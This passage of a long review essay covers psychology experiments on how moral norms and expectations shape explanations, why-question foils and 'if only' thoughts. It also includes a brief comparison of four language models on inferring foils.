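That makes these results hard to apply to the pens. The department's rule is very local, since it forbids professors to do what it allows assistants to do. If people's first impressions react to torture but don't adjust properly to wartime, they might not reflect a stationery policy at all. Still, killing may be a poor guide to milder rules, because most people have a strong aversion to it that no change of setting would remove.

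### Children

Young children call wrong acts impossible even when they have no deadline. Shtulman and Phillips (2017), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, interviewed 80 children and 101 adults about eight everyday problems. In one, Melissa doesn't want to leave her mother and go to school. People judged whether she could snap her fingers and make it Saturday, get her mother to come to all her classes, wear her pyjamas to school, or lie that the school is closed. The table gives the proportion of each kind of event that people said could happen in real life.

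| Kind of event | Ages 3.5 to 5.8 | Ages 6.4 to 10.5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible (making it Saturday) | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Improbable (mother comes to class) | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Unconventional (pyjamas at school) | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Immoral (lying about school) | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The youngest children thought that nearly half of the immoral events couldn't happen. They weren't reacting to wrongness in particular, since they ruled out pyjamas about as often as lies. This is a reason to doubt that a deadline makes adults judge as young children do. The children did judge impossible events less possible than immoral ones, though Shtulman and Phillips mention an unpublished experiment by Phillips and Bloom in which four- and five-year-olds ruled out both equally often.

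The children may have taken "could happen" to mean "is normal", so a second study, with 74 children and 78 adults, asked whether each event would require magic and whether the person could be punished for it. The results were the same, and Shtulman and Phillips conclude that children have to learn the difference between what could happen and what should happen.

In the story about the missing pencil, the older children were the ones who imagined the rule being kept. This suggests that judging misconduct impossible isn't enough to make people imagine this, since the youngest children are the most likely to judge it impossible. However, the youngest may have found the question too difficult.

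### What comes to mind first

In all these studies, the researchers wrote the options. Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022), in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, had 477 people think of their own. In one problem, a partner needs a medicine that the couple can't afford. In others, a friend on a hike gets her arm trapped in a crevice, or a friend arrives at a concert without his ticket. Participants read eight or ten problems and listed six or eight things they could do about each, in order.

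To compare open-ended answers, the researchers used language models that represent sentences as coordinates, with similar meanings close together. Different people's first answers to a problem were closer together than their later ones. People's ratings of their own ideas also fell from the first idea to the last, both in a group that rated how good the ideas were and in a group that rated how rational, moral, normal and probable they were.

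People may rate their first idea higher simply because it came first, so the researchers also had a language model score how positive each answer sounded. That score also fell for later answers, though it agreed only weakly with people's own ratings (a correlation of 0.28). The correlations between an answer's position and its quality are very high, mostly above 0.8, but each is based on only six or eight averages, so we can infer little from them about any one person. For example, one participant's first idea for the trapped friend was to "cut her arm off", and asking friends for help came fourth.

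The experiment shows that good options tend to come to mind early, but it doesn't rule out that bad ones come to mind too. The paper doesn't report how many people thought of stealing the medicine, the obvious immoral answer to the first problem, or when they thought of it.

### From what to do next to why it happened

Participants consider what Josh, Emily and the person with the sick partner could do to solve a problem, whereas an explanation looks back at something somebody has already done. The same story can call for different answers in the two cases. When the receptionist finds her desk empty, the obvious thing for her to do is borrow a pen, which is ordinary and harmless and will probably work. If people looked for alternatives in the same way when explaining what happened, borrowing a pen should be among the first they think of, but Besch and Gerstenberg say people neglect it.

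A default against wrongdoing also does not distinguish Smith from the assistant, because it would be neither immoral nor foolish for the assistant to leave the pens alone. It rules out only theft among the five ways the receptionist could have had a pen, so it supports the loose sense of the claim but not the strict one.

The default may still affect how people repair the event. Once they are thinking about Smith at the desk, they have to replace what he did with something else, and the sensible, decent options come to mind. They imagine him leaving the pens alone or buying his own, not taking the receptionist's pencils. But something else has to direct their attention to Smith, and the theories of abnormality and the experiments on attention are more informative about that than the deadline results.

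Even this smaller role depends on people drawing on the same possibilities when they look back as when they look ahead. Phillips, Morris and Cushman have proposed something similar. According to PhilLab's *Latest Works*, a page of summaries from Phillips's laboratory, the possible actions people consider lean towards the practically useful "across diverse cognitive tasks", probably mainly to help them decide what to do. Judgements of force are the best evidence that this tendency extends to looking back, because they concern an act that is already over. But they are still about what else one person could have done. Explaining why the pens ran out requires knowing what would have left one on the desk, and much of that was outside Smith's control.

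Cushman and Phillips suggest that this effect has a limit, because people may switch between two ways of evaluating the world (Medical Xpress, *The impossibility of immorality*, 2017). Morality constrains the first, which people use to govern their own actions and to think about people close to them. The second lets them consider bad behaviour in others, since, as Phillips says, it would be a terrible idea never to consider that something bad could happen to you. People who explain a bad outcome are often considering bad behaviour in others. But the participants were judging strangers like Josh and still showed the constraint, so it isn't clear when people switch from one to the other.

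People also rarely have to explain things under time pressure. With time to think, they call almost any immoral act possible, as the adults in Shtulman and Phillips's study did for 96% of the ones they judged. The findings on speeded judgements therefore extend to explanation only if people explain from their first impression without reconsidering it. That is plausible for a colleague complaining about the professors, but much less so for an accident investigator, who has to ask whether someone else could have broken the same rule.

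## Experiments on what a why-question is contrasted with

The children who worked out how the teacher could have had a pencil knew which outcome to aim for, because the experimenter named it in the question. People rarely name the alternative when they ask an ordinary why-question. If someone asks why the pens ran out, the listener has to guess the foil, which is the unstated alternative the speaker has in mind. If norms shape explanation, they may already influence that guess.

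An explanation has to mention something that differs between what happened and the foil. Willie Sutton's answer about the money is true, and it is a good reason to rob a bank rather than a bakery. But it doesn't explain why Sutton was a robber at all, because the money was also there for people who never stole any. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* splits "Why did Adam eat the apple?" into several questions, one of which is why Adam ate it and Satan didn't. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to some of these questions but useless for others.

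People get the joke in Sutton's answer because they can tell that he swapped one foil for another, although neither he nor the questioner mentioned a foil. Besch and Gerstenberg wanted to know how people infer these unstated foils.

### Kinds of contrast

Earlier researchers had mostly sorted foils into types. Besch and Gerstenberg credit Hilton (1990) and Van Bouwel and Weber (2002) with distinguishing property, object, temporal and norm contrasts, among others. For "Why did Professor Smith take a pen?", they might look like this:

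- Property: why did he take a pen and not a pencil?
- Object: why did he take one when Professor Jones didn't?
- Temporal: why did he take one today and not last Monday?
- Norm: why did he take one when he was supposed to buy his own?

A norm contrast is the only type whose foil is, by definition, what should have happened. But the types overlap. If Smith left the pens alone last Monday, "he left the pens alone" could be the foil of a temporal contrast or a norm contrast, and a listener can't tell from a list of types which one the speaker had in mind.

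Van Bouwel and Weber also doubt that every why-question has a foil. Some people ask out of curiosity and want to hear how something came about. Besch and Gerstenberg accept that a general question, such as why the sun is yellow, may work differently from the ones they studied. It is safer to assume a foil when the question is about a bad outcome, since people usually ask such questions because they expected or wanted something else.

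Context helps determine the foil. Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010), in *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, had people explain a sequence of events and varied the background to it. This changed how often people cited a mechanism and how often they cited a purpose. The evidence about foils is indirect, because a new background could make purposes more interesting without changing what people were comparing the events with. Besch and Gerstenberg also point out that it is unclear from this work which contextual cues people use.

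The foil affects what people look for. According to *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, somebody explaining why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate the cake will look for differences between people, not between foods.

### Why Sally opened the window

Besch and Gerstenberg tested three ideas about how listeners find the foil. People often ask why something happened because it surprised them, so the foil may be whatever seemed likely beforehand (prior expectation). People also find an imagined world more plausible when it resembles the real one, so the foil may be the alternative most like what happened (closeness). Finally, the listener knows what happened, which changes what else seems possible, so the foil may be what people think, looking back, could have happened instead (hindsight expectation). Besch and Gerstenberg predicted in advance that hindsight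 expectation would do best.

They wrote five short scenarios with three versions of each, which made 15 vignettes. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. The three versions Besch and Gerstenberg used were these:

- Only Frank wants cooler air, the window works better than the air conditioning, and it is hotter inside than outside.
- Sally and Frank both want cooler air, the air conditioning works better, and it is hotter inside.
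- Only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better, and it is hotter outside.

The 200 participants each read all 15 vignettes but answered only one kind of question.

| Group | People | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Foil selection | 51 | What did the person asking "Why did Sally open the window?" mean? |
| Prior expectation | 49 | What could happen next? |
| Closeness | 48 | What is closest to what happened? |
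| Hindsight expectation | 52 | What could have happened instead? |

Every group chose from the same three possibilities: Frank opens the window, Sally doesn't open it, or Sally turns on the air conditioning. The foil group saw them written as full questions, such as "Why did Sally open the window instead of turning on the air conditioning?" The prior-expectation group chose without knowing that Sally had opened the window.

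Different people answered each question, so Besch and Gerstenberg compared the percentage of each group that chose each of the 45 options (three per vignette). They tested whether options chosen more often as the foil were also chosen more often in each of the other groups.

| Predictor | Correlation with foil choice | Slope on its own | Slope with all three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight expectation | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
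| Closeness | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Prior expectation | 0.58 | 0.45 | −0.37 |

A slope of 0.82 means that an option 10 percentage points more popular in the hindsight group tended to be about 8 points more popular as a foil. Hindsight alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, and all three predictors together for 72%, so closeness and prior expectation added little.

The last column is hard to interpret because the predictors are strongly correlated. Hindsight expectation correlated at 0.86 with prior expectation and at 0.73 with closeness, and closeness and prior expectation correlated at 0.67. Hindsight answers resembled prior expectations slightly more than they resembled the foils they were meant to predict. With predictors this similar, a regression can separate their effects only by using the few options on which they differ.

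The negative slope for prior expectation means that when two options were equally popular in hindsight, people were less likely to choose the one that had been more popular beforehand as the foil. It doesn't mean that people avoid foils they had expected, because the slope is positive when prior expectation is the only predictor. If H is an option's share in the hindsight group and P its share in the prior-expectation group, then 1.16H − 0.37P equals 0.79H + 0.37(H − P). So an option was chosen more often as a foil if people thought it could have happened instead, and slightly more often still if it had gained support once they knew what Sally did.

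In the third version of Besch and Gerstenberg's own example, Frank seems the likely one to act before anybody does, since he is the one who is hot. Once readers know that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she was hot too or was doing Frank a favour. The remaining question is why she chose the worse remedy, so the air conditioning becomes the natural foil. That account is plausible, but the negative slope is weak support for it, because 15 vignettes are few and, as Besch and Gerstenberg warn, overlap between predictors can reverse a sign by itself.

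They also analyzed individual choices, because percentages within a vignette have to add up to 100 and so aren't independent. They treated each group's answers as a forecast of the foil group's choices and compared it with a baseline that gave each option an equal chance. The hindsight forecast was clearly better than the baseline, and the closeness forecast was somewhat better. The prior-expectation forecast was worse, presumably because it sometimes gave one option a high probability when the foil group preferred another.

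Across the 765 foil choices, the hindsight forecast assigned a typical probability of about 0.40 to the option a person chose, compared with 0.33 if all options were equally likely. When Besch and Gerstenberg used half of the foil group to forecast the other half, the figure was only about 0.42. People disagreed a good deal about what the questioner meant, which limited how well any forecast could do, and the hindsight forecast came close to that limit.

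The correlation of 0.82 is less impressive than it looks, because the two groups did rather similar tasks. Both knew what Sally had done and chose from the same three alternatives. The hindsight question was "What do you think could have happened instead?", and a foil is something that could have happened instead. "Expectation" is also a loose name for the answers, since the question was about what was possible.

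Besch and Gerstenberg call foil inference a social inference, in which the listener works out what the questioner found surprising. But they told participants to assume that the questioner knew everything the participants knew. A participant could therefore ignore the questioner and choose whichever foil made the event most puzzling to themselves. To show that people reason about the questioner's mind, an experiment would need a questioner who knows or believes something different from the participant. Besch and Gerstenberg propose this for future work.

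### Four language models on the same task

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes and questions to four language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B). They collected 50 answers from each model to each question, restricting each answer to the letter of the chosen option. The table shows how often a model's most common foil was also the most common among people, how well the model's hindsight answers predicted its foil choices, and how well its foil choices predicted people's, measured by cross-entropy (lower is better).

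| Model | Same commonest foil as people | Slope for hindsight | Variation explained | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 0.55 | 31% | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 0.55 | 37% | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 0.39 | 16% | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | −0.09 | 3% | 2.63 |

Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance, which would match people's most common foil in about 5 of the 15 vignettes. The two larger models usually agreed with the majority of people, and their foil choices correlated with their hindsight answers, though less strongly than people's did. With all three predictors in the regression, hindsight was clearly the best predictor only for GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-70B.

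The models look much worse in the cross-entropy column. Half of the people forecast the other half with a score of 0.86, and giving every option an equal chance would score about 1.10, which is lower, and so better, than all four models' scores. This is probably because 50 answers from one model mostly repeat the same letter, whereas 51 people spread their choices, and a confident forecast scores very badly if even a minority chooses something else. Llama-3.1-70B can therefore match the majority in 12 of 15 vignettes and still score worse than giving every option an equal chance.

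The same problem affects Besch and Gerstenberg's other test, in which none of the three predictors forecast any model's foil choices better than assuming that every foil was equally likely. They conclude that the models' foil choices are not reliably tied to their stated expectations, and sensibly suggest that people who put why-questions to a chatbot may need to state the foil. But sampling one model 50 times is more like asking one person 50 times than asking 50 people, so some of the mismatch reflects how certain the model is, not how it interprets the question.

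Even GPT-5.2 had to answer without written reasoning, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models.

### Norms and hindsight

None of Besch and Gerstenberg's three predictors measured what ought to have happened, and opening a window breaks no rule. The closest thing to a duty in their published examples is a couple's need to walk their dog once a day.

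If the stories had included broken rules, norms could have influenced answers to the hindsight question. Genç and Nyhout asked children almost the same question about the missing pencil, and the children mostly answered by having the rule-breaker keep the rule. Phillips and Cushman also found that hurried answers about what somebody "could" do shift towards answers about what he "ought" to do. So in a story with a broken rule, people would probably choose keeping the rule both in hindsight and as the foil. The two answers would correlate, but we wouldn't know whether people chose keeping the rule because they expected it or because it was right.

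Whether the two explanations agree on the foil for "Why did Professor Smith take a pen?" depends on how often professors obey the rule. If they nearly always do, people who infer the foil from norms and people who infer it from expectations will both guess that the questioner means "rather than leave the pens alone", because that is both what professors should do and what they usually do.

Now suppose that professors usually break the rule, as in the original story, and that they usually take a whole handful of pens. Today Smith took one pen.

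| Way of guessing | Professors usually obey | Professors usually take a handful |
|---|---|---|
| From norms | He leaves the pens alone | He leaves the pens alone |
| From prior expectations | He leaves the pens alone | He takes a handful |

The two foils need different answers. "Because the receptionist was watching" is a good explanation of why he took one pen and not a handful, but a strange one of why he didn't leave the pens alone. "Because he had left his own at home" is a good explanation of why he broke the rule, but doesn't explain why he took only one. Anyone who guesses the wrong foil will answer the wrong question, as Sutton did.

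In the second case, hindsight expectation could favor either alternative. Once people know that Smith took one pen, some will think he could have taken his usual handful and others that he could have done as he was told. We can't tell from Besch and Gerstenberg's data which answer would be more common.

A listener can also use the fact that somebody asked the question. If everybody knows that professors take pens, the questioner is unlikely to be surprised that Smith took one, and may be asking because they object. The receptionist, who keeps sending e-mails about the rule, is annoyed by another missing pen but not surprised. So the more common the breach, the more a question about it sounds like a complaint, and the more likely it is that the foil is Smith following the rule. A listener can therefore arrive at the norm-based foil by considering why anybody would ask, without any built-in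 preference for norms.

The contrast also depends on who is asking. A visitor who has never heard of the rule can't be asking why Smith broke it. Tone of voice matters too, as Besch and Gerstenberg acknowledge. If the speaker stresses "Smith", the question is why he, rather than somebody else, took a pen, and if the stress is on "pen", it is why he didn't take something else. Their written vignettes had no such cues.

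They also suggest that listeners may prefer foils they have a good answer for. In a story about misconduct, this preference could lead listeners away from the norm-conforming foil. Smith, for example, would no doubt rather explain why he took only one pen than why he took any. Sutton may have understood the question and chosen the foil that gave him a better reply.

### How to separate them

An experiment could separate the effects of norms and expectations if the required act, the usual act and the actual act were all different. For example, a shelf could hold pencils, pens, markers and rulers. Professors are allowed to take only pencils, but nearly all of them take markers. Professor Smith takes a pen. Participants read "Why did Professor Smith take a pen?" and say whether the questioner meant "and not a pencil", "and not a marker" or "and not a ruler".

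Listeners will choose the pencil if they go by what should have happened and the marker if they go by what usually happens. The ruler gives a baseline. Because Smith would also break the rule by taking a marker, this directly tests whether people neglect alternatives that violate a norm. A pencil may be more or less similar to a pen than a marker is, so the rule and the habit should be swapped for half of the participants, with markers allowed and pencils usual.

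The experiment would again need Besch and Gerstenberg's other three groups, plus one that says what Smith *should* have done. If more people chose the pencil as the foil than chose it in hindsight, norms would have an effect beyond that of hindsight. If foil choices matched hindsight choices, and those favoured the pencil, norms would be working through people's sense of what could have happened. In some versions the questioner should be a colleague who knows the rule, and in others a newcomer who doesn't. Listeners who consider what the questioner knows should stop choosing the pencil when the newcomer asks, while listeners who rely on their own sense of right and wrong should still choose it.

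This would test only which foil people infer. The claim also covers remote causes and later events, and testing those requires a question about an outcome, such as why the receptionist had no pen. Participants could answer by filling both gaps in "because ___ instead of ___". Somebody who wrote "Professor Smith took one" and "leaving it there" would have restored the norm, and somebody who wrote "the department bought a small box" and "a big one" would have chosen the remote alternative. The second gap would record what people had in mind in place of the cause, which causal ratings measure only indirectly. The experiment would be inexpensive, but nobody seems to have run it.

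### What listeners learn from an explanation

Listeners can also infer what was normal from the answer to a why-question. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that on the philosopher James Woodward's account, context only fixes the contrast, and how good an explanation is doesn't otherwise depend on who is talking to whom. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, instead ask what an explanation conveys to somebody who wasn't there.

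Their example is a flatmate who has to pass tests in both physiology and anatomy to get into medical school. You remember that she knows one subject well and the other badly, but not which. You hear her cheering and ask what happened, and she tells you that she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people infer that anatomy was her weak subject. They know that when an outcome needs two causes, speakers tend to mention the abnormal one, so they consider when they would have mentioned anatomy themselves.

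The first experiment tested this with 154 people in the analysis. Some watched animated billiard balls. Balls A and B each had to get past a blocker, and ball E then rolled through a gate. One blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Others watched an animated version of the motion detector story, in which the boss had told either Billy or Suzy to stay away that morning and both came in. For some people the outcome needed both causes, and for others either one was enough.

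Participants first chose between two explanations, such as "The motion detector went off because Billy entered the office" and the same sentence about Suzy. Then they learned that someone named Ben had seen a similar event and chosen a particular explanation. They knew the causal structure but not which cause had been abnormal, and had to infer which scene Ben had seen.

| Percentage who... | Both needed | Either enough |
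|---|---|---|
| Explained the event by the unlikely ball | 93 | 27 |
| Explained the event by the person told to stay away | 87 | 37 |
| Inferred that Ben's ball was the unlikely one | 90 | 43 |
| Inferred that Ben's person had been told to stay away | 91 | 41 |

In the first two rows, participants chose between sentences containing "because" instead of rating who "caused" something, so the results are closer to explanation than most of the evidence about norms. When both people had to be there to set off the alarm, nearly everybody explained it by the rule-breaker. When one was enough, 63% explained it by the person who was *allowed* to be there. An explanation that cites permitted conduct can't be an attempt to restore what should have happened, so the claim about norms must at least be restricted to outcomes that depend on the breach. However, participants chose from only two sentences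 written by the researchers, and neither gave the boss's instructions or the detector's wiring as a reason.

The second experiment, which analyzed responses from 143 people, reversed the task. Participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer from Ben's explanation whether both causes had been necessary. On a scale from 0 (either was enough) to 100 (both were needed), their ratings averaged 74 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one.

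Kirfel and colleagues compare these answers with the predictions of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In the choice task, 87% of participants cited the abnormal cause when both causes were needed, and 33% did when either was enough. If both structures are equally likely at first, hearing the abnormal cause cited raises the probability that both causes were needed to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725, close to the 74 that participants gave.

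For the normal cause, they put the matching probability at 0.275, again close to participants' answers, but that figure looks like a mistake. When both causes were needed, 13% of people cited the normal one, compared with 67% when either was enough, so the formula gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Participants, whose answers averaged 27, therefore drew the right conclusion from a normal cause but were more cautious than the formula justifies.

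So a speaker can convey that someone broke a rule without mentioning the rule. If you know that the pens ran out because two people took them, and a colleague tells you that it happened because Professor Smith took one, you can guess that Smith wasn't supposed to. You can make that guess just by knowing how people usually talk, without imagining Smith keeping the rule. Kirfel and colleagues point out that if everybody cited normal causes where they now cite abnormal ones, listeners could draw the same inferences. The results therefore show that speakers and listeners share a habit, but not that imagined alternatives produce it.

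Blame is a less likely source of the habit in these experiments, since people don't blame a billiard ball for getting past a blocker, and the scenarios with balls and with people gave nearly the same results. But the habit may have been unusually fresh in participants' minds because they had just chosen an explanation themselves. Those who had chosen the abnormal cause when both causes were needed, and the normal one when either was enough, also drew the strongest inferences about what Ben had seen.

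### What listeners learn from "if only"

People who hear someone wish that things had gone differently can also infer what probably happened. Xie and Beck (2022), in *The bidirectional relation between counterfactual thinking and closeness, controllability, and exceptionality*, took classic stories that prompt "if only" thoughts, removed the detail that prompts them, and asked readers to guess it from what a character said afterwards.

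One story was about Mr Bianchi, who gets home too late to save his wife. Forty-nine students read about two men in this position. Mr Bianchi talked about how things might have gone otherwise, and the other man only described what had happened. The students had to decide which man had been delayed by his own decision to go to a bar and which by a flock of sheep. Forty-seven decided that Mr Bianchi was the one who had gone to the bar.

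In another story, based on Kahneman and Tversky's fatal drive home, the wives of two men killed in accidents commented on what had happened, and only one mentioned how things could have been different. Of 120 students, 85 (71%) thought her husband was the one who had taken an unusual route. At least one of her remarks had nothing to do with the route, since she said that on a Tuesday he would have been working at home.

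The results for near misses were less consistent. When 42 students compared two travellers who had missed a plane, most thought that the one who said "if only" had missed it by less. They answered similarly about two men who had forgotten to post an insurance form before a fire. But when 80 other students read about only one traveller and were asked whether he had missed the plane by five minutes or an hour, just 27 chose five minutes. Xie and Beck suggest that these students relied on their knowledge that planes mostly leave on time.

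That contrast makes the other two results look less secure. Students who read about both men could see that the men differed only in their comments, and they learned from the question that one had gone to a bar and the other hadn't. They had little other information. Xie and Beck acknowledge that in ordinary conversation, people hear one person's regrets and may infer much less from them.

Xie and Beck explain their findings with norm theory. They propose that people think "if only" to bring an exceptional event back into line with the norm, so a listener who hears the thought can infer that the event was exceptional. This is close to saying that people restore what should have happened, except that a norm here is what people would expect from experience, not what they think is right. Many people would also disapprove of visiting a bar on the way home to a dying wife, so the students may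 have heard guilt in Mr Bianchi's words and matched it to the more blameworthy delay. None of the stories contrasted a broken rule with an innocent choice, such as Smith taking a forbidden pen and the assistant taking a permitted one.
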